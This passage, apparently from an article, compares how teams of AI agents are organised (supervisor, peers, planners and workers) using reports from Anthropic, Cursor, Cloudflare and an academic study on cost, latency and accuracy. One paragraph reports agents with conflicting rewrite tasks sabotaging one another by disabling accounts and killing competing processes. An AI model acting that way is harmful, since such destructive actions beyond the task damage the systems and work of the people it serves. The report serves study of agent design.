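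The comparison doesn't separate the effect of supervision from that of extra computation. Anthropic says teams help mainly because they use enough tokens, and that token use explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, another web research test. The comparison also didn't include a team of peers. The leader's most important job appears to be dividing the work clearly. When an early version of the leader told subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the car industry's 2021 shortage and two others repeated each other's searches on supply chains in 2025.

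Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, moved from equal agents to a hierarchy. At first, agents chose their own tasks from a shared file. Each had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't take the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the speed of two or three.

Cursor replaced the locks with a system that rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult work. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

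The company then split the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers ran at once and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Lin says the new structure solved most of the coordination problems.

This is evidence that a team can benefit from an agent that assigns work, but it offers little evidence about whether a supervisor should review that work. Cursor added an agent for quality control and resolving conflicts, then removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Workers sent their changes straight to the shared code.

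Lin gives no measurements comparing the two structures on the same project. The number of lines doesn't show how well the browser works, and the company was also changing its prompts, which Lin considers more important than the models or the surrounding software.

Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and says that prompting them to organize in different ways "did not make much difference". One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a "CEO hierarchy" prompt put one agent in charge of giving assignments. The company says the games were bad in all three versions, so a real benefit from hierarchy may not have shown up in the final product. The company's charts average the results across the three prompts, so they can't show whether having a CEO made coordination easier.

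The choice of model had a much clearer effect. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running newer models merged most of theirs. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, this was largely because each agent kept to its own files, which avoided conflicts but meant the agents hardly worked together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while sharing files extensively.

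In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and check one another's findings. Another agent made the final decision about each reported flaw. In the comparison group, agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
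|---|---|---|---|
| Working independently | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Coordinating | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |

The independent agents had to search the core code, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and made roughly half of their findings outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when it counts only the core code, although the coordinating agents look three times as efficient overall. The groups had only 12 findings in common, so a builder could benefit from using both. The experiment can't show how much the peer review contributed, because the coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

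Teams without a common supervisor had more serious trouble when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents began to sabotage one another's work, for example by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. A planner that assigned all three tasks could have noticed the contradiction before any work began.

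Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a team of agents that only reviews code. When an engineer proposes a change, up to seven specialist agents examine it for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinator then removes duplicate findings, drops those it considers trivial or false, and decides whether to approve the change. If it is unsure about a finding, it can read the code itself instead of relying on the specialist's report.

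The coordinator can block a change that contains a critical problem, but it is instructed to lean towards approval, and a single warning isn't enough for a block. An engineer can override a block by commenting "break glass". This gives the coordinator authority while limiting the damage from a false alarm.

Cloudflare's first attempt, a single prompt that asked a model to find bugs, produced vague suggestions and reported errors that didn't exist. But the company describes that prompt as "half-baked", and the later agents had detailed instructions about what to ignore. A single reviewer with equally careful instructions would have been a fairer comparison. Cloudflare says that its team of agents flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy", but we can't tell from this how many bugs the team misses.

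### Where to put the strongest model

Anthropic's research system and Cloudflare's review team both use their strongest model as the supervisor. Kim and colleagues tested this choice on web research by pairing a strong model with a weak one from the same company and swapping their roles.

| Company | Strong supervisor, weak workers (%) | Weak supervisor, strong workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 21 |
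| Anthropic | 37 | 42 |
| Google | 18 | 23 |

Strong workers did better in all three pairs. The gaps are small for a test with 100 questions, but they give builders a reason to try both versions. The choice probably also depends on which role is hardest. In web research, a supervisor can't use a document that its workers failed to find. In Cloudflare's system, the coordinator has to recognise false alarms from several specialists, so it may need better judgement than the specialists.

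### Tokens, delays and bottlenecks

In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, independent agents 11.4, peer teams 26.1, supervised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Peer and supervised teams used similar resources, unlike the two teams that wrote the laptop reports, and each took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

Anthropic reports a similar increase. Its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents use about 15 times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

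Even a large gain in accuracy may not justify such an increase. If a supervised team takes 3.8 times as many turns as one agent and completes 1.8 times as many financial tasks, it uses about twice as many turns per completed task. That could be worthwhile for an analyst whose mistakes are expensive, but not for someone who needs thousands of routine answers.

Larger teams may cost disproportionately more. Kim and colleagues fit this formula to the average number of turns, where *n* is the number of agents:

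turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Both figures are extrapolations, because the main experiment used teams of only three or four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while supervised teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

A team can use more tokens and still finish sooner, because its agents work at the same time. Anthropic says running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But its lead agent waits for every subagent in a group before it continues, so one slow search can delay the whole team. The lead agent also can't redirect a subagent that has started in the wrong direction.

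This problem grows with the size of the group. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of finishing within five minutes, a supervisor waiting for seven agents will have every report by then only 70% of the time. Cloudflare therefore stops most specialists after five minutes and the whole group after 25. A time limit keeps engineers from waiting indefinitely, but a stopped agent might have found a bug that the others missed.

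Cloudflare also saves money by matching the review team to the change. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, while any change to security-sensitive files gets the full team. The specialists read the background to a change from a shared file, because copying it into seven prompts would multiply that part of the cost by seven. Cloudflare ran the system 131,246 times over 30 days, and the median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98, according to a summary on daily.dev. Before Cloudflare had this system, engineers often waited hours for a first review from a colleague.

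Agents in flat teams don't have to wait for a supervisor, but they can still get in one another's way, as with Cursor's locks. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents that shared a limited job queue and had no other way to coordinate began checking it up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Ordinary software that gave each agent a turn could have prevented this without a supervising agent.
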